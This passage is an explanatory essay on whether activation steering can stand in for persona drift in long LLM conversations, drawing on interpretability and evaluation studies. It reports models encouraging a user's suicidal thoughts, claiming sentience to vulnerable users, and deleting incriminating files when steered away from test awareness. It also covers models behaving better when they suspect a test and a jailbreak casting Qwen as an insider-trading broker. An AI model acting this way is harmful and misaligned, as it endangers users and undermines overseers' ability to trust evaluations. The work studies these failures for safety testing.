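# Can activation steering stand in for behaviour that only emerges over long conversations?

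## The two things being compared, and what a stand-in would have to do

Each reply from a large language model depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so the model's behaviour can change as the conversation grows. Conversation drift is a change of this kind that builds up without anyone instructing it. In activation steering, an experimenter changes the model's behaviour directly by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activations while it runs. Steering works from the first reply, whereas drift takes a long conversation to appear, so people who test models for safety would like to know whether a steered model can stand in for a drifted one.

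*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such testers worry about. Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Over the conversation the model moved away from the Assistant, the helpful persona it is trained to adopt by default, and ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts, which a test of only the first reply would have missed.

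Developers do test models over long conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a score for "character drift", defined as "losing desirable character traits during very long interactions". One of its scenarios simulates many months of conversation with a user who has become heavily dependent on the model.

Running full conversations is slow and takes a lot of compute. Suppose a tester has 200 scenarios and wants to see the fiftieth reply in each. That takes 10,000 replies from the model and as many messages from a simulated user, and within each conversation the replies have to be generated one after another. Testing a fix means repeating most of this work, because a fix that alters an early reply alters everything after it. Steering would need only 200 replies, one per scenario. An intermediate option is replay, in which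 the tester gives the model a finished transcript as if it had taken part in the conversation. Replay avoids the wait, but someone still has to produce the transcripts.

### How a transformer carries a conversation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A chat program writes the whole conversation as one text, with markers where each turn begins, and splits it into tokens (short words or fragments of words). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds to the numbers in every list. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation at that layer.

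Attention lets a token's activation take in information from earlier tokens. Without attention, the activation on the word "it" could hold no information about what "it" refers to. From each token's activation, every layer computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the results into weights that sum to one, with larger weights for better matches, and mixes the values in those proportions. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel in each layer.

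After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same however much text follows. Software keeps them in memory to avoid computing them again. These stored token states, which engineers call the KV cache, may cover tens of thousands of tokens by turn fifty. Nothing else carries over from one turn to the next. The model's weights do not change during a conversation, and it keeps no separate mood or running tally. If the program deleted the stored states and fed in the same transcript, the model would rebuild them, apart from small rounding differences. Some products add notes from earlier sessions or summaries of old turns, but these also reach the model as text.

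Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, have a compact notation for this. In words, it reads:

> activation on token *i* = F(activations on earlier tokens, token *i*)

F is the model's computation with its weights fixed. Whatever makes a model behave differently at turn fifty must enter through the first of the two inputs and act again on every new token. The architecture allows either one broad shift, such as toward another persona, that thousands of stored tokens all carry, or many small influences, such as a promise in turn three, the user's vocabulary, and a dozen earlier replies that each conceded a little. One added vector seems much better suited to imitating the broad shift than the many small influences.

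### Directions, projection and the added vector

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, which makes it a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some differences in meaning or behaviour correspond to directions in this space, so activations on text with a certain trait tend to lie further along the direction than activations on text without it. An activation's projection onto a direction is how far along that direction it lies. For a direction of length one, the projection is computed by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products.

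For example, in two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3×1 + 4×0 = 3 onto the direction (1, 0). Adding the vector (−2, 0) moves the activation to (1, 4) and lowers the projection to 1. The activation (1, −9) also has a projection of 1, although it is far from (1, 4).

Steering does this addition inside a running model. The experimenter chooses a steering vector (usually the mean activation on text showing a trait minus the mean on text without it), multiplies it by a number, the steering strength, and adds the result at one or more layers. Lu and colleagues add theirs at a middle layer on every token, and set the strength relative to the typical length of the activations there. In the notation above, steering becomes:

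> steered activation on token *i* = F(steered activations on earlier tokens, token *i*) + strength × steering vector

A long conversation changes the input to F, while steering adds a constant to its output. The layers above the steered one compute their keys and values from the shifted activations, so a steered model also stores altered states for the tokens it has read. But attention draws on different parts of a conversation for different tokens, so the first forty-nine turns may strongly influence one word and not the next, whereas the added vector is the same on every word. A steered and a drifted activation can also have equal projections on the chosen direction and differ in all the others, as (1, 4) and (1, −9) do if the chosen direction is the first coordinate.

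### Four meanings of "stand in"

The claim that steering can stand in for drift may mean any of four things. They are listed from weakest to strongest, each with the kind of work it can support.

| Claim | What has to agree | Use that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | Steered replies read like drifted ones | Illustrating drift; writing practice cases for human reviewers |
| Matching rates | Many behaviours occur about as often in both | Estimating how a model behaves at turn fifty; comparing two models |
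| Transfer | A fix or monitor performs alike on both | Choosing a fix; deciding when a monitor should raise an alarm |
| Shared cause | Steering changes the same internal variable that the conversation changes, and this variable produces the behaviour | Explaining drift; predicting it in kinds of conversation nobody has run |

Similar text is cheap. A novelist could write a convincing drifted reply, and so could a model with instructions to act the part.

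A stand-in has to match the rates of many behaviours, because the tester can adjust the steering strength to match any one of them. Say a drifted model flatters the user in 30% of its replies. Some strength of a flattery vector will probably give about 30% as well, so the tester learns very little from that match alone. The match is more informative if the same strength, without further adjustment, also gives the right rates of refusals, factual errors and unusually long answers. A steered model with a one-line prompt cannot reproduce some behaviours at all, such as forgetting at turn fifty an instruction from turn three, because it has no earlier turns.

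Steering can produce a behaviour at the same rate as long conversations do, yet monitors and fixes developed on the steered model can still fail on one that drifted over a long conversation. A monitor that reads the model's activations and was tuned on steered replies may have learned to detect the added vector, which is large and identical on every token. It could then miss a real conversation that goes wrong. Similarly, subtracting the steering vector necessarily undoes the steering, but it may not help a drifted model. A filter that reads only the finished reply and blocks encouragement of self-harm should work about equally well on both models, since it depends only on the text. Someone who needs only that filter doesn't need the behaviour to have the same cause in both models.

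Evidence that steering and drift share a cause is useful when testers generalise beyond the cases they have checked. If steered and drifted replies agree in fifty conversations about grief, that is weak evidence about a fifty-turn coding session, unless there is reason to think the same variable moves in both. The cause may also be only partly shared, since steering might reproduce one contributor to drift and leave out three others. And a shared cause does not guarantee the weaker claims, because a vector that acts on exactly the right variable will still produce garbled text if the strength is too high.

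### Construct validity

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for seventy years. They call it construct validity, the degree to which a test measures or reproduces what it is meant to, rather than something similar. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) made the term standard. One of its examples is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. To decide between the two, the tester has to check things they predict differently, such as whether the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness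 or with the students' career aims.

The same distinction applies to steering. It is easy to check the prediction that a vector makes the model flatter people. Even if it does, the claim that the vector puts the model in the state it reaches after fifty turns is only one interpretation. The vector might simply make the model agreeable, which would also lead it to flatter people.

Cronbach and Meehl also discuss substitutes, such as a multiple-choice spelling test that takes the place of dictation. To carry conclusions over from one test to another on correlation alone, they require the two to agree so closely that neither has any reliable variation of its own. If the agreement is looser, an investigator must either treat the tests as separate measures or go on to construct validation. For the second claim, this means that a moderate correlation between steered and drifted behaviour across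 a set of models would not be enough for a tester to drop the long conversations.

They also accept that two procedures that look nothing alike can measure the same thing, provided that a well-supported theory ties both to one quantity. For example, physicists use entirely different methods to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, but both count as measurements of temperature. So the difference between adding a vector and having a conversation is not, by itself, an objection to steering. But no theory as solid as the theory of heat connects the two.

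Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) take a stricter view in *The Concept of Validity*. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlations can be evidence that a test is valid, but they don't make it valid. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues adopt this causal view in *Rethinking psychological measurement* and contrast it with current guidelines, which tie validity to whether interpretations of test scores are acceptable.

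The causal reading fits the fourth claim closely. Its first condition, which is easy to overlook, is that long conversations move some internal variable that produces the changed behaviour. If "drift" is a loose name for several unrelated changes, no vector can reproduce it, however carefully it is made. The second condition needs a small adjustment, because a psychological test measures a state while steering sets one. For steering, the condition is that the vector moves the same variable as the conversation does. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, raise construct validity as a problem for this kind of work. They found that the same direction can represent different things at the start and end of a conversation, and that steering along it can have very different effects at different points.

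Cronbach and Meehl warn that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is supposed to check, and this may be true of long conversations used to check steering. The simulated months with a dependent user are an example. Anthropic examined an early version of the model with a tool that turns activations into short descriptions in English. The model appeared to handle the user well, declining to make major life decisions for them and repeatedly pointing them to friends, family and a therapist. However, the tool's descriptions included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", although nothing in the conversation mentioned a grader. If those descriptions are right, the simulation may have shown only how the model behaves in long evaluations. Researchers would then need to compare a steered model's replies with real long conversations as well as simulated ones.

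### A precedent: steering a model to treat a test as real use

Developers have already used steering to imitate a condition they could not easily arrange. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and the more capable models often recognise tests. To find out how much of a model's good behaviour depended on this recognition, Anthropic steered the model away from internal representations of being tested and observed how it behaved.

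Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, reports results from 100 invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model said it suspected a test in over 80% of cases and misbehaved in none. With steering, it voiced this suspicion less often, and some of the vectors led it to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of cases. Ten random vectors of comparable size produced no misbehaviour, which is evidence against the explanation that any steering of that strength would cause it. The effect depended heavily on the scenarios, and misbehaviour stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes. Anthropic concluded that the model's good conduct depended partly on its awareness of being tested. Even under the most effective steering, the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which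 did so in about 11% of the same scenarios.

This was an informative claim about rates, but there is some reason not to read more into it, since the steered misbehaviour did not look quite like the natural kind. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without any reasoning about the deletion, which Anthropic notes is unusual when unsteered models misbehave in such scenarios. Steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes whatever actions are available, or it may just have made the model reason worse.

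Anthropic then tested whether the representations it had steered also matter without steering. It took 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier version of the model and checked whether the strength of four of these representations predicted which replies would be bad. Among the replies that did not mention a test, their strength was a weak predictor. This is some evidence for a shared cause, but it leaves most of the variation between replies unexplained.

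Results from a newer model also make this finding harder to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a similar experiment on Claude Mythos 5, using three vectors related to testing and, for comparison, five unrelated ones, such as the contrast between a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. Only one of the test-related vectors had a clear effect, lowering the model's stated suspicion and raising its misbehaviour. Anthropic describes the unrelated vectors' effects on misbehaviour as comparable to or smaller than that vector's, so the rise may not come from reduced awareness of testing. A vector contrasting tests with ordinary conversation, which in 2025 had made a model delete files instead of refusing, now had no more effect than the unrelated ones. Anthropic adds that test-related vectors may carry other signals along with awareness of testing, and that its own experiments support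 an outside finding that the test-versus-conversation vector may also make the model chattier and friendlier.

To learn whether a steered model behaves like a model in real use, a tester would need to compare it with real use at similarly high stakes, and Anthropic writes that it has no reliable source of such transcripts. Its 2025 report ended by calling for more realistic tests. A tester interested in behaviour at turn fifty can get the real conversations needed for comparison. Fifty-turn conversations are slow and expensive, but anyone with access to a model can run a few dozen and check whether the steered replies match the real ones before relying on steering in place of several thousand more.

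## How behaviour changes as a conversation grows

"Drift" covers at least three changes. A model can lose a role its instructions gave it, such as a vampire or a patient tutor. It can move away from the Assistant, the character it plays by default. It can also keep its character but change the beliefs it states or the actions it chooses. The first two changes usually run in opposite directions. A model that stops playing the vampire tends to return to the Assistant, whereas Llama 3.3 70B had moved away from the Assistant by the time it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. A vector that pushes a model away from the Assistant might therefore imitate the second change, but it would push the wrong way for the first.

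### Losing an assigned role

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of over 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character about its life and tastes in half of the conversations and asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, in the other half. The researchers then cut each conversation off at ten points and added test questions after each cut, which is a form of replay.

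In both settings, the models slipped out of character and back into their ordinary behaviour, and they did so faster when the user wanted practical help. The number of word patterns that distinguished in-character replies from default ones fell by 41% between the first round and the last. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about killing someone painfully by discussing pressure points, but after 102 rounds it refused. Larger models held their roles better, but even the largest lost some of the character. None of the conversations came close to filling the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), so the instruction to play Lestat was still in its input.

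*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the role of a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models acting as judges rated those turns on a symptom scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. Some of that fall may come from the subject matter, since the judges saw only four turns at a time, and a student who has already described the trouble with homework may just talk about something else.

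### Leaving the Assistant

Coding agents hold some of the longest conversations in everyday use. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who worked with Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code. Their main test uses one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps (single actions such as opening a file). At 12 positions they copied the conversation, told the model to set the coding aside, and asked it a personal question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so the question could not affect later measurements. In a fresh chat, models tend to answer that they have no preferences, but after hours of debugging, some simply answer "Python".

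A Claude model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like). For comparison, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. On five questions about coding and the model itself, the gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of 23 models from ten organisations. There was practically no gap on factual questions, such as 7 times 8.

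The same sessions affected whether models followed instructions, as well as harmless choices such as naming a favourite language. Ding and colleagues told four Claude models to output one command with no introduction. The models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after the real session than after filler, depending on the model. A simple program checked the format, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

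The results for the personal questions depend on which model is the judge. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, a Claude judge found an average gap of +0.17, a GPT judge found −0.12, and the average over five judges was +0.04. The judges did agree on which models drifted more. However, all 23 models read a session that Claude had produced, so they may have been copying Claude's chatty first-person style. Nobody has yet measured how far each model drifts in its own sessions. Replaying a transcript from another model can cause the same problem, because the transcript contains that model's habits.

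Chat logs from people who reported harm show a much more serious departure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, occurred much more often in longer conversations. Length may have contributed to these messages, but they may also have prolonged the conversations. Romantic messages tended to come before long stretches of further conversation, perhaps because users keep talking to a chatbot that declares its love. Because the study covers only 19 users, all of whom reported harm, it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary long conversations go this way.

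Models also develop habits when they talk to each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between two copies of one model and then between different models. They converted each reply into a point in a 384-dimensional space where texts with similar meaning lie close together. Debates between copies began in much the same place for every model but ended in a region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor, largely regardless of topic. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the others.

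When different models debated, they drew each other away from their usual regions. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way towards where its partner ended up when that partner debated a copy of itself, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. Claude Haiku's partners also started commenting on the conversation. The models' opinions did not follow such a simple pattern. Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout, while GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes ended up supporting it.

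Replies also moved off the line between the two end regions, by 73 to 89% of the distance between those regions. Some of this is ordinary variation between replies, which can spread across 384 dimensions. Still, a single direction describes the change poorly, at least in the space of finished texts.

Whether these models left the Assistant persona is debatable, since flattery and commentary may be the Assistant's own habits when no human is there to interrupt. Ko and Geiping recount a more extreme case from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked freely, over 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

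### Changing beliefs and choices

A model can also change its answers without any obvious change of character. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a belief shift as a change in the model's response to the same question after context has accumulated:

> p(y | x, no context) → p(y | x, c)

Here x is the question, y the answer and c the accumulated text. A shift in behaviour has the same definition, with an action in place of y. The actions imply a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant implies a position on veganism.

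The context came from two kinds of setting. In the "intentional" settings, another model argued against the tested one, either in an open debate or over ten rounds of persuasion with a set technique, such as supplying facts. The questions concerned moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In the "non-intentional" settings, the model instead read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched those figures on the web, and then answered 51 political questions. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed.

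| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
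| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The largest numbers are the least relevant to drift, because they come from settings where an opponent was pushing the model. They also don't all reflect a decline in safety, since Claude often refused the risky requests, and this tended to persuade its partner that they were harmful. Reading is closer to unintended drift. The small percentages call for some caution, because a model may answer differently when asked the same question again, even with nothing in between.

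Statements and actions also changed by different amounts. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 25% of its statements and 40% of its actions, while GPT-5 changed more statements than actions. A tester could therefore steer a model until its stated opinions match those of a drifted model and still fail to reproduce the drifted model's actions.

After the models read a text, their stated opinions moved towards its politics. Geng and colleagues then blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. In one test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative material, and still changed 83 to 90% with those sentences removed. They conclude that the overall framing of the text matters more than particular facts in it. That would be consistent with a single broad shift inside the model, which one vector could plausibly imitate. But a long book still contains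 thousands of small cues after 200 sentences are removed, so the experiment can't rule out many separate influences.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to agree with users more when given context from two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. The increase was largest with memory profiles, reaching 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These profiles condense what a system has learned about a user, so a large change in behaviour does not always require a long text.

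### How much simulated users can show

The users in these experiments were not real people, except in the donated coding sessions, the harmed users' logs and the data of Jain and colleagues. The friend who listened to the ADHD student was a model. In the role-play experiment, the user's messages came from a fixed list, so they could not change in response to the character's replies. Such a design will miss any drift that depends on both parties responding to each other, as when a lonely user answers a warm reply with a warmer one.

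Simulated users who do react behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 human participants on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and rarely showed realistic frustration, and the tested models succeeded more often with them than with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, worked with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users also bring out different failures than people do. Both studies concern tasks such as shopping, so they don't show whether simulation exaggerates drift or hides it. A cooperative simulated user might hide drift by never provoking the model, or exaggerate it by never interrupting mutual flattery as it builds.

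Some drift may come from the software that runs the simulation. When two models talk, a program has to show each of them the conversation so far. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) compared a standard transcript with one that labels each message as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model reading it. The relabelling reduced persona drift in all three models tested. It also eliminated echoing, in which one model gradually takes over the other's language and stance. A tester who tuned a steering vector to match behaviour under the standard transcript would partly be reproducing an effect of how the messages were labelled.

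### What a stand-in would have to match

**Onset.** Ding and colleagues measured four Claude models at closely spaced points early in the main session. The table shows the drift gap at five of those points. Most of the figures are uncertain by about ±0.4.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
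| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

Steering at a fixed strength resembles the pattern in Sonnet 4.5, whose gap was present from the first step. To imitate Sonnet 4.6, however, the tester would have to leave the vector out for the first few steps and then add it. Steering is also hardly needed for a change that is complete by step 25, because a short piece of a real session will produce it. Steering would save the most work where behaviour changes late.

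Studies disagree about what happens after the onset. Across the 57 coding sessions, the gap was already present a tenth of the way in and then shrank slightly. Ding and colleagues mostly showed the models a limited window of the session, but they saw the same pattern with full transcripts. The gap also persisted through compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to save space. Over 169 compactions, the average change in the gap was −0.03, which is too small to count as a reset.

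Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, also found that drift levels off. They compared a model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which served as their reference for staying on task. Their measure D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and rises as they differ. To each model's results they fitted

> change in D from one turn to the next = a + b × D

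If b is negative, D tends to fall after a high value and settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6. Random noise also makes b negative, because an unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a lower one. Better evidence that D settles is that it stayed roughly level, although the conversations were short, with only eight turns in one of the two set-ups.

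The ADHD student, by contrast, was still losing symptoms at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that in task-oriented conversations the other party keeps bringing up the goal, while the student's friend never restated the role. In Geng and colleagues' persuasion experiments, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing up to the tenth. One steering strength can therefore match a conversation at one point at most. For example, a strength that reproduces the opinions stated at round four may not reproduce the actions taken at round ten.

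**Dependence on topic.** When Ding and colleagues shuffled the coding session or swapped in an unrelated one, the shift stayed about the same, so it depends more on the kind of content than on the particular history. Lu and colleagues found the most drift in conversations about therapy and philosophy and almost none in coding. Yet Qwen 3 32B, one of the models they tested, showed a drift gap in all 57 of the sessions that Ding and colleagues collected. Both findings may be right, because Lu and colleagues measured the replies within the conversation, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. A model could keep writing normal code but answer those questions differently. A stand-in would have to reproduce both behaviours, which would be difficult for a vector that is identical on every token.

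**Differences between models.** Among the models that Ding and colleagues tested at all 12 positions, the average gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B, which became slightly more Assistant-like, to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Models from the same company can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a gap of −0.05, far below Haiku's. Newer models vary just as much. On a smaller set of sessions in September 2026, the gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6.

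These differences make it hard to compare models by steering them. Steering GPT-6 and Opus 5 at the same strength shows how each responds to a vector, but gives little evidence of which would drift in use. To set the strength for each model separately, the tester first needs to measure how far that model drifts in long, real conversations.

Ding and colleagues reversed the change in behaviour by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the question. The exchange reminds the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences and gives an example of a bare one-line answer. In a test on ten sessions, it raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect did not weaken over 20 further exchanges.

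Calling this "restored" is generous, though, because the reminder nearly dictates the answer to a question about a favourite language. It also took Sonnet 4.5 from an average of 1.47 after filler to the maximum of 3, well above its starting point. The control exchanges are more informative. They had the same form but covered topics such as unit conversion, and they still raised Sonnet 5's score by 0.4 to 0.6. Apparently, any short, orderly interruption reverses some of the drift.

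Leins and colleagues tested the timing and content of reminders over 1,200 conversations. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35 to 38%, and a brief reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22 to 27%. Overall, giving reminders on a fixed schedule was not clearly better or worse than giving them only when the score had moved too far. The best method, which slowed the decline by 87%, used a second model to compare recent behaviour with the target and write an instruction about whatever had drifted. On the fixed schedule, the score dropped again between reminders. One likely reason is that the program deleted each reminder after a single reply, whereas the 78-token exchange stayed in the conversation, where later tokens could attend to it.

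The same messages would be an easy way to test a steered model. If a reminder restores a drifted model's usual behaviour but doesn't change a steered model's, a fix that works on one may fail on the other. There is some reason to expect this difference, because steering keeps adding its vector at every token after the reminder, while a conversation that has changed topic may stop causing drift.

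## What accumulated context does inside the model

To explain drift, some researchers measure how far a model's activations move along a direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters. Others measure how much attention still goes to the original instructions once it is spread over thousands of later tokens. A steering vector could plausibly reproduce movement along a direction, but it has no obvious way to reproduce the instructions' loss of influence.

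### How the Assistant Axis is built

To find a direction for "being the Assistant", Lu and colleagues collected examples of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) playing other characters. They drew up 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, some ordinary (gamer) and some strange (oracle, hive). For each role, they wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and had each model answer the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. The questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, invite different answers from different characters.

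A second model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the replies that did not take on the role and averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the rest. The average is the role vector. They did the same for 1,200 replies in which the model behaved normally, and then subtracted:

> Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default Assistant − mean of the role vectors

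The second mean covers only fully played roles. A high projection on the axis means a reply's activations resemble those of the default Assistant.

A separate analysis suggests that this direction is a natural one. Lu and colleagues looked for the directions along which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, the top direction ran from characters like bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant near the consultants' end. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction). Gemma had almost the same top direction before chat training, so that training probably did not create it.

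The axis is a limited measure of drift. It comes from single replies to explicit instructions, so using it means comparing a drifted conversation with deliberate role-play. It also captures only a small part of the model's activity. Even all the persona directions together account for only 19 to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat, and most of the rest probably reflects the topic and wording of the reply.

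### Where conversations end up on the axis

Lu and colleagues then ran conversations about coding, writing, therapy-like topics, and the philosophy of AI. Each domain had five invented users with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users in separate runs, to check that the results didn't depend on which model simulated the user. The tested models had no system prompt.

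In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they ended up much lower on the axis. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. Each point on the published curves averages the conversations that lasted until that turn, so the last points include fewer conversations. Reading the curves as drift also assumes that the axis means the same thing at turn 15 as at turn 1.

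Within conversations, the model's position also depended on the type of message. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical advice kept the model near the Assistant end. Projections were lowest after messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional vulnerability.

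### Whether the shift accumulates

The most important result for steering comes from a regression by Lu and colleagues, which used each user message to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. They converted the messages, about 15,000 per tested model, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. These numbers explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the model's previous reply.

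To see why this matters, compare two simple accounts of how a conversation might move a model:

> Current input: position at turn t = f(message t) + noise
>
> Accumulation: position at turn t = position at turn t − 1 + g(message t) + noise

Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicts the model's position well but the change in position poorly. If each message gave the model a lasting push, the reverse would be true, because the position would be the sum of all the pushes so far.

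The current-input account also predicts roughly this low figure for the change. Suppose the message explains 65% of the variance in position and the rest is noise that differs from turn to turn. The change between two replies then depends on two messages and two noise terms. If successive messages were unrelated, the later one would explain about 33% of the variance in the change. Successive messages usually resemble each other, which lowers the figure. If the positions predicted from them correlate at 0.55, the figure falls to 10%.

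This still doesn't settle the question because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the user's message depends on the conversation so far. Someone who writes at turn 12 that they have stopped talking to their friends would probably not have written it at turn 1, and the model's earlier replies may have encouraged it. Because the message reflects this history, it could predict the model's position very well even if all eleven earlier turns had contributed to that position.

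Another problem with the regression is that it pools all four domains. A message about panic attacks shows that the conversation is therapy-like, and those conversations sit lower on the axis. The regression could therefore score well just by separating the domains, without capturing much about what happens from one turn to the next.

One of the case studies gives more direct evidence that later messages can undo a shift. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass safety training) that told it to play an information broker dealing in insider trading. Qwen's projection dropped, and dropped further when the user asked about the broker's background. Requests for ordinary explanations raised it again. After enough of these, Qwen was back in the Assistant's range, even though the jailbreak was still in the context. It refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts,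 after consistently answering the earlier ones. However, this is a single conversation. The return also took several messages, which suggests that recent history had some effect too.

A cleaner test would put the same final message after different histories and compare the projections. Ding and colleagues did something close to this with Qwen 3 32B. They asked it the same questions in a fresh chat and after about 3,000 tokens of a coding session, and its projection was lower after the session. This comparison did not include filler text of equal length, so length alone could explain some of the difference.

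Conversation history can also change behaviour without the effect building up over time. In the coding sessions, the change appeared early and did not grow. One explanation is that the model responds to the kind of conversation it is in, which may take only a few exchanges to establish. Further turns of the same kind would then sustain the change without increasing it.

*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, a workshop study, also found that topic and user have a large effect. It covers 2,940 simulated conversations between Gemma 2 27B and users with contrasting personality styles, such as ironic and diplomatic. Projecting the model's activations onto directions for personality traits showed that the model mirrored the user's style without being told to. The styles differed by 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations, so the two groups hardly overlapped.

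When users had no assigned personality, the topic category explained 53 to 64% of the variance in the model's position among these traits. For example, creative writing and politics lay at opposite ends of a direction from agreeable to antagonistic. These figures compare whole conversations, so they cannot distinguish a model that adopts a tone immediately from one that moves towards it over many turns.

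### Position on the axis and harmful behaviour

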